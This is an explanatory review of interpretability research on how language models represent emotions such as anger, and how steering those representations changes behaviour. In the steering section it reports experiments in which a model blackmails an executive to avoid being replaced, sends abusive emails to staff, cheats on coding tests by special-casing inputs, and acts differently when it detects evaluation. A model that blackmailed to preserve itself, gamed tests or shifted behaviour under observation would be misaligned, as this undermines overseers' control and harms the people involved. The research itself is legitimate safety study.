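The tests above used the same emotion directions for everyone in the text. To test whether the model has separate directions for different speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI and gave each speaker a random emotion, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy AI. Speakers' emotions are often correlated in ordinary conversation, so without random assignment, a direction for the human's anger would also capture the AI's usual reaction to it.

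The researchers could then compute four directions for each emotion, depending on whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

| | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker directions for an emotion are very similar, and so are the two other-speaker directions. But present-speaker and other-speaker directions are nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity is close to zero). The direction for the user's anger on the user's turn is therefore almost the same as the direction for the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turn. The user's anger has a quite different direction once the Assistant starts to answer.

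The original emotion directions, which came from stories, are closer to the present-speaker directions. Across about 6,300 transcripts, the two sets of readings correlated at 0.65 on average. On the 12 test messages from the probing studies, they agreed least for "calm" and "loving", two of the emotions that matter most in replies to upset users.

When a user insults the Assistant, the usual anger direction, applied to the Assistant's reply, mostly measures anger in the reply itself. The measurement could be low even if the model still represents the user as furious. Researchers would need the other-speaker direction for anger to check whether it does.

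Neither kind of direction is specific to the Assistant. The researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and also presented the dialogues as stories told by the Assistant, and got very similar directions each time. They can't rule out an Assistant-specific representation that their method missed. Still, the result fits Hollowell's finding of a similar arrangement of emotions in a base model.

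The other-speaker directions seem to include a reaction to the other person's emotion. The researchers steered the model's reply to the message "Hi, Claude." Adding the present-speaker direction for anger produced a garbled, threatening answer. When they added the other-speaker direction for anger instead, the model apologised for an inconvenience the user had never mentioned. The other-speaker direction for fear led it to offer reassurance, although several outputs for other emotions made little sense.

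The similarities between directions support the same conclusion for anger. The present-speaker directions most similar to other-speaker anger are "sorry" (0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). The closest matches for other-speaker happiness, "astonished" and "disgusted", are harder to interpret. Across all the emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (r = −0.47), but valence showed no such pattern (r = 0.07).

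These matches might come partly from the dialogues. The researchers point out that Claude may have written a pair of emotions more convincingly when one seemed a natural reaction to the other. Random assignment would then not fully separate the user's anger from the apology that usually follows it. A high other-speaker reading for anger during a reply could mean either that the model represents the user as angry or only that the reply is apologetic.

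### The search for a lasting emotional state

A person who has just had an argument may still be angry while discussing something else. The emotion directions are local, so they would miss this kind of lasting state. To look for such states, Sofroniew and colleagues trained the 15-emotion probe described earlier on five kinds of dialogue, each with a preamble describing the character's emotional state, and held out 10% of the data for testing.

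| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

All five results are far above chance, but the probe did better when characters hid their emotions than when they expressed them, which is suspicious. For four of the five kinds of dialogue, a model wrote the character's lines from an instruction that named the emotion, and it may have left traces of the emotion in the wording. For the neutral-topic dialogues, the researchers instead attached a new preamble to a conversation that had nothing to do with the emotion, and accuracy was about half as high. This suggests that much of the accuracy on the other four kinds came from such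 traces.

The remaining 38.6% may show that the model carries some information about a stated emotion into unrelated talk, at least for a short time after the preamble. But the probe failed on ordinary documents, so it isn't a usable measure of lasting anger.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if the model keeps a lasting emotional state for a character, that state is probably either nonlinear or implicit in the information that attention uses. Attention, the part of a layer that lets one token position retrieve information from earlier positions, could retrieve an insult whenever it became relevant, so the anger reading would not need to stay high in between.

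### Emotion deflection

While searching for a lasting state, the researchers found another set of directions. They generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one of 15 emotions and displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 combinations. In one example, Cameron has missed a promotion for the third time and is privately desperate, but calmly praises the colleague who got it. For each hidden emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over the speaker's turns and subtracted the average across all hidden emotions.

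The new directions have very low cosine similarity to the original ones, which suggests that the model represents Cameron's hidden desperation differently from openly expressed desperation. The new direction for anger is active when someone says "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in a situation that would make most people angry, and it promotes tokens related to anger. The researchers call this emotion deflection, because the direction seems to mark a speaker who stays outwardly composed when the context implies anger.

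The anger deflection direction partly reflects what a speaker shows in place of anger, since it is more similar to the original directions for "docile" and "hurt". But these displayed emotions explain only a small part of the direction. When the researchers removed nearly all of the space that the original emotion directions occupy, each deflection direction kept about 80% of its length, and what remained still promoted words for the hidden emotion.

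A steering example shows how deflecting anger differs from having none. David is furious about his wife's infidelity, and a friend asks whether she can help. Without steering, the model has David say that he is angry enough to kill his wife. When the researchers add the anger deflection direction, he says he is hurt and had thought they had a good marriage. When they subtract the original anger direction, he says he is very happy, which does not fit the situation.

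When a user insults the model and it answers calmly, the anger deflection direction becomes active, but the original anger direction does not. Sofroniew and colleagues reject the interpretation that this is hidden anger, partly because of a test in which the model, acting as a company's AI assistant, can blackmail an executive who threatens its position. The anger deflection direction was active while the model drafted a politely worded threat, but steering with deflection directions had little or no effect on how often it chose blackmail. The researchers would have expected hidden anger to increase the rate. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because hidden anger would not necessarily lead to blackmail.

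The name "deflection" may also be inaccurate, because the deflection directions were active on some strongly positive messages too, which the researchers cannot explain. Nearly all the hostile and positive messages were about the model itself, such as "You are a good AI", while the comparison messages were about injustice, quiet evenings or simple facts. The directions might respond partly to personal remarks about the model, or to the guarded tone it uses when answering them. Testing equally blunt attacks on someone else would help to check this.

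### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. Anthropic compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect how the actor behaves.

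The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that even this claim is too strong. They base their argument on what emotions do, rather than on models' lack of a body or conscious feeling. In their view, emotions help people interpret situations and then reorganise how they think and act. Fear narrows attention to the threat and speeds up decisions. Anger makes people more sensitive to violations of norms and readier to confront someone. These changes last for an episode and fade when the situation resolves.

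Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude evaluates situations somewhat as people do, but they consider the emotion directions too uniform. They cite a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies in which individual emotions did not consistently activate specific brain regions. Later work found that the same emotion looks different across people and occasions. A "fear" direction that is always the same therefore seems to them more like the learned meaning of a word than an emotional process.

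The comparison with the brain is weaker than it looks. Each direction is uniform because it is an average over 1,200 stories, and single instances probably vary widely around it. The probes of Reichman and colleagues, for example, identified the emotion in human-written text less than half the time. A direction in activation space is also a pattern across thousands of numbers, which is not much like a single brain region. But Goldenberg and Gross are right that a consistent direction alone is not evidence of an emotional state.

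Separate evidence supports their suggestion that the directions capture word meaning. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the decoding part of the Claude study with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. Averages of these vectors could identify a story's emotion, even on new topics and when the story never named the emotion. Such stories can still contain words associated with the emotion. One of the Claude study's stories about desperation never uses the word, but its main character faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. Hollowell also found much of the arrangement of emotions, apart from arousal, in Gemma's static token vectors. Identifying emotions in stories is therefore poor evidence that a model does more than associate words.

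The anniversary test is better evidence. The sentence about the party has the same words in both versions, and so the same static vectors, but the late-layer readings differ. The near-orthogonality of the present-speaker and other-speaker directions is less convincing because angry people and the people answering them use different words, so static vectors might produce a similar separation.

Goldenberg and Gross also object that Claude's emotion representations affect its output without reorganising its processing. They point out that a model runs the same sequence of layers for every token, and they see no narrowing of attention and no lasting shift in how it weighs new information. But what the attention mechanism retrieves depends on the activations, so a strong emotion direction could in principle change which earlier parts of the text the model uses, even though the sequence of layers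 is fixed. The Claude study didn't measure this, so reorganisation is untested.

They also say they would change their minds given evidence that emotion representations cause sustained changes across several parts of the system's processing. The system need not be biological. They compare it to a group under threat, which can focus on the danger and decide faster even though it has no single body. For anger, researchers could test whether an insult early in a conversation makes the model quicker to object to minor norm violations in later, unrelated messages.

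Sofroniew and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. They acknowledge that human emotions usually persist, whereas the directions they study are local. But a language model can use attention to retrieve information from earlier in the text, whereas a brain needs continuing activity to maintain a state. An Assistant that seems upset throughout a conversation may be reactivating the same emotion concept at each step. They therefore suggest that persistence may be the wrong test for language models.

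This explains how a model could behave consistently without a lasting state, but it doesn't show that the model has the kind of carry-over Goldenberg and Gross are looking for. A calm observer can also recall an insult when it becomes relevant, whereas an angry person's anger affects how they handle things unrelated to the insult. The anniversary test can't distinguish recall from carry-over, because the state of the marriage is relevant to the party.

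Williams (2026), a philosopher, argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that pleasant and unpleasant states belong to someone, a property he calls "mineness". Being in pain differs from thinking that someone else is in pain, and from playing a character who is. The directions seem to lack mineness, because Claude uses the same ones for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters. Williams also notes that an actor can keep track of an injured character's pain without being hurt. This point is compatible with Anthropic's use of the actor comparison, because the actor's beliefs about the character can still shape the whole performance.

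Sofroniew and colleagues recommend interpreting their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behaviour. They do not claim that models feel emotions as humans do. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts and that these representations affect its output, but they disagree with Sofroniew and colleagues about whether that is enough to call the representations functional emotions.

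## Steering studies: adding and removing anger

The evidence that emotion representations influence what a model writes comes from steering. Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test four behaviours in Claude Sonnet 4.5: choosing between activities, blackmail, cheating on coding tests and harshness towards users. They report results for anger, or the closely related "hostile" direction, for every behaviour except cheating.

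### Choices between activities

The researchers wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from creative work to serious crime. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, covering every pair in both orders, and compared the scores it gave the answers "A" and "B". They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by whom they beat. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

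Next, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words naming that activity. Activities with higher "hostile" readings had lower ratings (r = −0.74), and those with higher "blissful" readings had higher ratings (r = 0.71). However, the model could represent fraud as hostile but rank it low for other reasons.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers split the activities into two groups of 32, added an emotion direction at a strength of 0.5 to the words for one group only, and repeated the comparisons. Adding "hostile" lowered the average rating of the steered activities by 303 points, and adding "blissful" raised it by 212. A drop of 303 points would put the spreadsheet task level with "be compared unfavorably to another AI system", which had a rating of 1070. On the usual Elo scale, that drop would reduce an activity's win rate against an equally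 rated activity from 50% to about 15%.

The researchers did the same with 35 emotions in all. The effect of adding an emotion's direction closely matched the correlation between its readings and the original ratings (r = 0.85). The base version of the model gave a similar result (r = 0.87), so the link between these directions and preference seems to come from pretraining. "Hostile" and "blissful" readings correlated with preference at almost every layer, but adding the directions had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

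This experiment is weaker evidence about hostility in particular, because the pattern mostly follows valence. The researchers had Claude rate how pleasant each emotion is, and these ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well the emotion's readings correlated with preference. Adding "hostile" may lower an activity's rating largely because hostility is unpleasant.

The preference experiment also used very strong steering, at a strength of 0.5. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to describe an activity while they added the "hostile" vector to the words that named it. At 0.3, the model described explaining science in simple terms as "exposing your own ignorance and insecurity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned science and only insulted the user, so in the preference experiment the model may have partly lost track of which activity it was judging. Confusion can't explain the whole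 result, since "blissful" raised ratings at the same strength. But some of the 303 points may reflect a choice between an ordinary activity and hostility with no clear content.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that can read a company's emails. The emails reveal that the company will wipe and replace Alex in seven minutes, that only the chief technology officer, Kyle, can prevent it, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model reasons in a private scratchpad and can then send emails. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to ever blackmail in this scenario. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs.

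Adding a little anger made the model blackmail more often, with the rate peaking at a steering strength of about +0.025. The rate fell at higher strengths, but the model did not become more restrained. In a transcript at +0.1, it sends abusive emails to Kyle's wife, the chief executive, two colleagues and the whole staff. Once everyone knows about the affair, the model can no longer threaten to reveal it, so this doesn't count as blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that extreme anger disrupts planning. The falling rate is therefore a misleading measure of harm, since Kyle is arguably worse off than if the model had threatened him privately.

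In the transcript, the model accuses Kyle of betraying "American interests" for the sake of a "global direction", but neither idea appears in the published scenario. The researchers wrote six versions of the scenario, so the transcript may come from another one. If so, the different prompt could explain some of the difference from the unsteered runs, because a story about betrayal gives a character more to be angry about.

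As with anger, the model often emailed the whole company when the researchers subtracted "calm" at a strength of 0.1. At half that strength, it still blackmailed Kyle, but in a panic, writing "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" in its scratchpad. So the loss of planning might come from extreme agitation of any kind, with anger as one way to produce it.

Valence explains the preference results but not the blackmail results, since adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Arousal doesn't explain the blackmail results either, because nervousness is a high-arousal state and subtracting it made blackmail more common. With nervousness subtracted, the model planned its threat calmly and its reasoning included few moral reservations, whereas unsteered runs usually include some worry about ethics even when they end in blackmail. The blackmail results are therefore better evidence than the preference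 results that individual emotion directions have effects of their own.

Desperation and calm had the clearest effects. The researchers also tested them on coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. One task asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. All the lists in the tests go up in regular steps, so the model can cheat with a formula that works only for such lists. The table gives results for the blackmail scenario and for this task, all at a strength of 0.05.

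| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These differences are too large to be chance if the number of runs was reasonable. In a related analysis, the researchers ran each version of the blackmail scenario 50 times. At that number, 22% and 72% would be 11 and 36 cases of blackmail. Desperation also increased cheating across all seven coding tasks, from an average of about 5% when it was strongly subtracted to about 70% when it was strongly added. Calm had the opposite effect, with the average falling from about 65% to about 10%.

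### Harshness towards users

In another test, users make unlikely claims or push back against the model's answers. The researchers scored each reply for sycophancy (agreeing when the model should not) and harshness (unnecessary criticism or negativity). Adding anger made replies harsher but did not reliably make them less sycophantic. The effect on sycophancy was mixed and depended on the steering strength.

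Adding fear or desperation also made replies harsher, so this effect was not unique to anger. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while subtracting any of these reduced sycophancy but made replies harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a trade-off between sycophancy and harshness, and suggest training models towards the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who can disagree warmly.

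In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggests coincidence and proposes that the user paint something specific, date it and wait. With "loving" added at 0.1, it calls the ability a profound gift. With "loving" subtracted, it raises much the same doubts as without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swears at the user, says they are having a breakdown and orders them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. This last reply sounds angry although nobody added anger, so angry-sounding output doesn't show that the anger direction produced it.

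### Emotion circuits in an open model

Adding a direction to the residual stream doesn't show which parts of the model normally produce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for these parts in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. Each layer of the model has an attention sublayer, made of several heads that work in parallel, and a feed-forward sublayer, made of thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

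The researchers began with 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and banned emotion words from the text. They instructed the model to respond to each of the 480 events in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, using instructions such as "Always reply in anger." For each event and emotion, they took the activation at the last input token and subtracted the event's average over the six emotions. They then averaged the results for each emotion across all events.

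This design has an advantage over stories about angry characters because the model had to reply angrily to good news too, such as a successful product launch, so the anger direction can't simply represent bad events. Its drawback is that the instruction names the emotion. The directions for the six emotions were already perfectly separable at the first layer, before the model could have worked out much about the event or its reply. In the early layers, at least, the anger direction may mostly represent the word "anger" from the instruction.

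Wang and colleagues identified the neurons that contribute most by multiplying each neuron's activity by the projection of its fixed vector onto the emotion direction. For example, a neuron with an activity of 4 and a projection of 0.5 contributes 2. They tested attention heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how far the emotion reading fell.

They then tested the top-ranked neurons and heads on 480 new events, with the emotional instruction still in place. Switching off two to four neurons per layer lowered the emotion reading sharply, but switching off as many as 128 lowered it only slightly more. Switching off a handful of attention heads had a similarly large effect. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons or heads had almost no effect, on average, over ten draws.

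The ablation results support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that these components are necessary for emotional expression. They measured the emotion reading inside the model, not whether its replies were still angry. They also chose neurons that add to the emotion direction, so switching them off was almost certain to lower the reading. The random controls don't solve this problem, because a random neuron usually adds little to that direction. These controls match the number of components but not the size of the disturbance. Khan and colleagues had to correct for the same difficulty when they deleted their emotion space. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, masked such neurons, and Wang and colleagues describe its results as inconsistent or trivial.

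The researchers then built a "circuit" for each emotion from about 560 neurons and attention heads, taking more from the sublayers that most influenced the final emotion reading. They removed the emotional instruction and changed the activity of these components by the average amount the instruction had changed it. They compared this method with ordinary steering and with telling the model which emotion to use. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply's style matched the intended emotion.

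| Method | Success for anger | Average for six emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reply in the emotion | 100% | 98.96% |
| Adding the emotion direction | 93.33% | 91.22% |
| Changing the circuit | 98.1% | 99.65% |

Changing the circuit worked slightly better than the written instruction on average, but slightly worse for anger. Going by the percentages, the circuit change failed on ten of 2,880 replies, nine of which were meant to be angry. The written instruction was therefore still the most reliable way to get an angry reply from this model.

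The researchers changed each component of the circuit by the amount that the instruction to "reply in anger" had changed it, so they were partly replaying the instruction's effect. The result shows that a small set of components is enough to produce that effect, but not whether the same components respond when a user provokes the model.

Circuits for different emotions had few neurons in common (an average overlap of 0.056) but shared many attention heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads carry general emotional context, while the neurons are specific to each emotion. In the middle layers, though, activations for anger were close to those for disgust. The low overlap is evidence that the anger neurons differ from those for joy or fear, but it doesn't show whether they are also used for hostility, which was not among the six emotions.

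The results only partly transferred to a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding the directions for happiness and surprise succeeded more than 92% of the time, but adding those for anger, sadness, fear and disgust succeeded less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues think that safety training made the model resist negative emotions. But the same model followed written instructions to express each of the six emotions at least 84% of the time, so it could still write angrily after that training. Perhaps the method found poor directions for the negative emotions, or added them at the wrong layers. Repeating the test on the base version of Qwen would help separate these explanations.

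### Whether any large vector would do the same

Khan and colleagues checked their steering against random vectors of the same size. The Claude experiments instead compare emotion directions with one another.

For some results, this comparison is enough to show that the type of vector matters as well as its size. The "blissful" and "hostile" vectors changed preferences in opposite directions at the same strength, and the effects of 35 emotions closely followed their natural correlations with preference. Random disruption would not produce that pattern. The Qwen result also supports this conclusion, because adding directions with the same method made the model sound happy but not angry.

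The evidence for anger itself is weaker. As steering strength increases, anger's effect on blackmail rises and then falls, and we would expect the same fall from any vector large enough to disrupt planning. The rise at +0.025 is harder to attribute to disruption, since small disturbances should not make a model better at using leverage. Testing a few random directions at that strength would still provide a useful baseline, because an unrelated vector could also raise the rate above the unsteered 22%. Steering with three unpleasant emotions also made replies harsher in each case, but without a random baseline we can't tell how much of this came from emotion.

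Incoherent output is another sign that steering has damaged a model's processing. Adding anger garbled the output in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* and in the "Hi, Claude" test. In the blackmail test, however, anger disrupted the model's strategy more than its language. The furious transcript is fluent and its emails are in the correct format, but the model no longer pursued its interests sensibly.

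These failures happened at different strengths and in different models, so they don't show that anger damages language more than other emotions do. In the "Hi, Claude" test, several other emotions, including "proud", also produced garbled text. Angry writing is also often broken and repetitive, so some apparent damage may be the model imitating a rant. To distinguish damage from imitation, researchers could give the steered model a task with a correct answer, such as arithmetic, and compare its accuracy under anger and under other directions of the same size.

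### Angry words or angry behaviour

A simpler explanation of anger steering is that it only adds angry vocabulary. The direction does make angry words more likely, and a model also tends to continue text consistently. Once it has written a furious sentence in its scratchpad, it is likely to write a furious email, even if the direction had no other effect on its decisions.

This account predicts some of the results. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model "How does he feel?", started its answer with "He feels" and added emotion directions at a strength of 0.5. Each direction made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. With anger added, the model described clenched fists and bared teeth. The obscene reply about the paintings may have a similar cause. The "calm" direction suppresses the obscenity and the word "desperate", so subtracting that direction directly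 increases the probability of both.

Other tests show that the directions don't insert angry words into every reply. When the researchers asked "What just happened?" while adding anger, the model replied that it needed more context, and the only hint of anger was the word "THIS" in capitals. It also didn't invent a broken mug or a dishonest neighbour, so the direction had not simply reproduced the plots of the stories it was derived from. When asked how it felt, the model answered that its systems were running and it was ready to help.

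The preference experiment is stronger evidence against the vocabulary account. The researchers added the direction to the words for an activity in the question, and the model answered with a single letter. Adding the "hostile" direction still changed the model's choices, even though the model had no chance to write angry words that could then influence its answer.

The coding tests on desperation similarly show that the same behaviour can occur with or without emotional language. Adding "desperate" made the model cheat more often, but its reasoning about the list task showed no visible emotion. It noted that a formula would pass the tests, then wrote code that checked only ten entries and assumed the rest followed the pattern. Subtracting "calm" made the model cheat just as often, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

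There is no equivalent result for the "angry" direction. In both the blackmail and harshness tests, the model writes freely while the researchers steer it, so its own angry words could influence what it does next. Researchers could test this by adding anger only while the model reads the emails, stopping before it writes. They could also remove the part of the direction that promotes angry words, then check whether the rest still makes blackmail more common.

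### Whether forced activations reveal anything about normal ones

Even if anger steering changes behaviour in a specific way, the model might never reach such a state without intervention. Comparing the added amount with natural readings helps to judge this. Across the 64 activities, "hostile" readings ranged from −0.026, for learning about new topics, to 0.029, for helping someone stalk a former partner. If these numbers are cosine similarities, like the study's other readings, adding "hostile" at 0.5 would raise a reading near zero to about 0.45, a change about eight times the whole natural range. This is another reason not to take the 303-point drop as the size of a normal effect.

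The steering strengths used in the blackmail tests are much closer to normal. An increase of 0.025 is less than half the difference between the two activities just mentioned, while 0.1 is almost twice that difference. The comparison is rough because the readings are averages, and the reading for a single token can be much higher. But it suggests that the peak in blackmail is more relevant to ordinary use than the furious emails at +0.1.

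Wang and colleagues also used fairly strong steering. They scaled the added vector to eight times the root mean square of the activation, which is the activation's length divided by the square root of its number of dimensions. Activations in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 dimensions, so the added vector was about 14% of the activation's length (8/√3,072). They added this amount at each of ten consecutive layers, which makes the total change considerably larger. Their 93% success rate for anger shows that the direction can produce angry replies, but it is weak evidence of how often the direction does so without steering.

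For desperation and calm, unsteered runs show the same pattern as the steering results. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario without steering. The model blackmailed more often in versions where its "desperate" reading before the reply was higher and its "calm" reading was lower. Six versions is a very small sample, and they may have differed in other ways that encouraged blackmail. Still, the match with the steering results makes it more likely that the desperation direction also encourages blackmail in normal runs.

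Adding anger can make blackmail more common, but the model also seems able to blackmail someone without much anger in its activations. In an unsteered blackmail transcript, the anger reading is high on Kyle's panicked message and on his reprimand to his lover for using his work address, but low while the model writes its threat. The model may therefore arrive at blackmail in different ways with and without steering.

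Subtracting a direction seems closer than adding one to a test of what the model normally relies on, and subtracting "desperate" reduced both blackmail and cheating on the list task to zero. But subtracting a fixed amount differs from ablation because it makes the reading negative if the natural reading was lower than that amount. A negative reading is a new state rather than the absence of desperation. Since the "desperate" and "calm" directions have opposite effects, strongly subtracting one may act partly like adding the other. None of the Claude results described here comes from ablating the anger direction.

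Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring models for strong readings of emotions such as desperation or anger and responding with extra checks on the output. A monitor for anger would have missed the politely written threat. It might also flag good behavior. In transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, the anger direction was active while the model refused harmful requests, including one for features designed to make children addicted.

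Researchers could test whether the anger direction contributes to refusals by deleting it while the model processes a harmful request, and deleting a matched control direction in a second set of runs. If refusals became less frequent only when the anger direction was deleted, the direction would be contributing to them. If the refusal rate didn't change, the direction's activity during refusals might only reflect how outrageous the request is.

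## Insult experiments: what abuse changes inside the model

In the steering experiments, researchers added anger directly to the model's activations. A user's insult can affect the activations only through the text, and a model might process "You're an idiot" without its activations moving far along any emotion direction. To test this, researchers have to send abuse to an unsteered model and measure its activations along those directions.

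The most detailed study of this kind, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), looked for pain rather than anger. It defines pain broadly, as a state that is unpleasant, happening now and one's own, so grief and humiliation count as well as injuries. It leaves open whether models can suffer. After outside researchers reanalysed the first version, from September 2026, the team added many controls. The results below come from the third version (October).

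### Building a pain direction

The researchers assembled 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical injury, psychological pain (such as grief), social pain (such as humiliation), moral injury (having to act against one's values) and cognitive pain (such as repeated failure). The other five are controls that each share one property with pain: fear, negative emotion, bad events (such as taxes), harmless bodily sensations (such as the feel of a weighted blanket) and neutral statements (about things like trains).

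Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon. They subtracted the average for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then cleaned the result much as in the Claude study, but using the controls instead of neutral dialogues. They did this once with sentences that followed a rigid template and once with freer ones. In most of the conversation tests, they averaged the two readings.

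The 25 open models, 11 of them base models, came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. On sentences held out from the calculation, the freer version of the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, and the rigid version did so with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94. The direction also responds a little to injury itself, since sentences about injuries that don't hurt, for example because the body part is numb, scored below the pain sentences but above all the other controls.

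The negative-emotion sentences matter most for anger. The researchers wrote them mainly about anger and disgust, to keep sadness out of the category. These sentences are among the controls for the pain direction, so the subtraction removes much of what pain and anger have in common. The researchers also made a negative-emotion direction by subtracting the neutral sentences from the negative-emotion ones. This is the closest the study comes to an anger direction, but it is rough. The ten categories are equal in size, so it is based on about 20 sentences, compared with 1,200 stories for each emotion in the Claude study.

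### Readings on 420 conversations

Tagliabue and colleagues then wrote 420 short conversations, 20 in each of 21 categories. In 11 categories, the user does something to the model, such as gaslighting it, repeatedly rejecting its work, denying that it is a person, insulting it, accusing it of moral failure or threatening to shut it down. In five, the user is suffering, for example from grief or a broken arm. The last five are neutral, such as casual chat and factual questions. The researchers took readings at the reply position and converted them into z-scores separately for each model. The table gives the averages over all 25 models.

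| Conversations | Pain | Negative emotion | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| User suffering | −0.60 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.79 | −0.74 |

Harm aimed at the model produced higher pain readings than user suffering did in all 25 models, and higher readings than neutral conversations did in 23. The other two directions, by contrast, rose for almost any unpleasant conversation, and slightly more when the user was suffering. A high negative-emotion reading is therefore not specific to anger, since a conversation with a grieving or injured user can also produce one.

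Among the 11 kinds of harm, gaslighting had the highest pain reading (+0.85), followed by repeated rejection (+0.72), then denial of personhood and insults (both +0.64). Tedious tasks (+0.05) and passive aggression (+0.08) barely differed from the average. Threats of shutdown raised fear (+0.70) much more than pain (+0.23), which makes sense if the model represents them as a future danger rather than a present harm.

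It is not very surprising that insults raise the reading on this direction, because the pain sentences included humiliation and exclusion, and the direction made from the freer sentences promotes words such as "shame", "worthless" and "rejected". The result shows that the direction carries over from statements about people to conversations with a chatbot, but not that insults have something in common with burns. Users describing a migraine or a kidney stone produced the lowest pain readings, at −1.43, below even factual questions.

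### What the z-scores say about size

A z-score of +0.64 means that the average insult conversation lay 0.64 standard deviations above the average of all 420 conversations in the same model. If the readings follow a bell curve, that is higher than about 74% of them. The score indicates rank but is a poor measure of how far the insult moved the model.

Suppose that one model's readings average 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An insult that gives a reading of 5.064 then has a z-score of +0.64. In another model with the same average and a standard deviation of 10, the same score would require a reading of 11.4. The first shift might be too small to affect anything later in the model. Standardising makes it possible to average results from 25 very different models, but it discards the absolute size of each shift, which we would need to compare an insult with, for example, the steering strengths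 in the Claude experiments.

Zero is also arbitrary, because it is each model's average score over a particular collection, more than half of which is abuse and other unpleasant treatment. A positive score for harm therefore forces the rest of the collection to be negative overall. The −0.60 for user suffering means that it scored below this average, not that the model represents the opposite of pain. A collection with fewer insults would have given every category a higher score.

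Comparing categories of conversation on the same direction is safer than comparing scores across directions, because each direction has its own unit. For example, insults scored about one standard deviation above neutral conversations on the pain direction, but we can't use the scores to conclude that an insult causes more negative emotion than pain.

### The same words aimed at the user

The model might be responding to the word "idiot" rather than to being called one. To test this, the researchers rewrote 60 conversations so that users said the same things about themselves. For example, "You're an idiot. A very polished idiot." became "I'm an idiot. A very polished idiot." The starting values differ slightly from those above because this test used a revised set of conversations, in which most of the harms could happen to anyone, not only an AI.

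| Conversation | Pain | Negative emotion | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults aimed at the model | +0.58 | +0.79 | +0.59 |
| Same insults aimed at the user | +0.12 | +0.68 | +0.38 |
| Denying that the model is a person | +0.70 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Users denying their own personhood | +0.19 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Rude criticism of the model | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Same criticism aimed at the user | −0.15 | +0.26 | −0.11 |
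| Neutral | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.74 |

When users insulted themselves instead of the model, the pain reading fell from 0.94 to 0.48 above its level in neutral conversations, so about half of the rise depended on the target. The anger-like negative-emotion reading fell only from 1.55 to 1.44 above neutral, keeping about 93% of its rise.

The small remaining difference in negative emotion could still be real. The reading was lower for self-insults in 19 of the 25 models, which would be unlikely by chance if the models were independent. However, they belong to five families, and some are base and assistant versions of each other, so they are not independent. The researchers also found that the drop in pain was larger than the drop along any single random direction, but they don't claim this for negative emotion.

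The three kinds of harm also affect the two directions differently. Denying that the model is a person raised the pain reading more than insults did, but the reading on the anger-like negative-emotion direction was much lower (+0.14 compared with +0.79). Insults are angry almost by definition, but a user can deny the model's personhood in an even tone. The anger-like direction therefore seems to track the tone of the message, and the pain direction seems to track what the message does to whoever it addresses.

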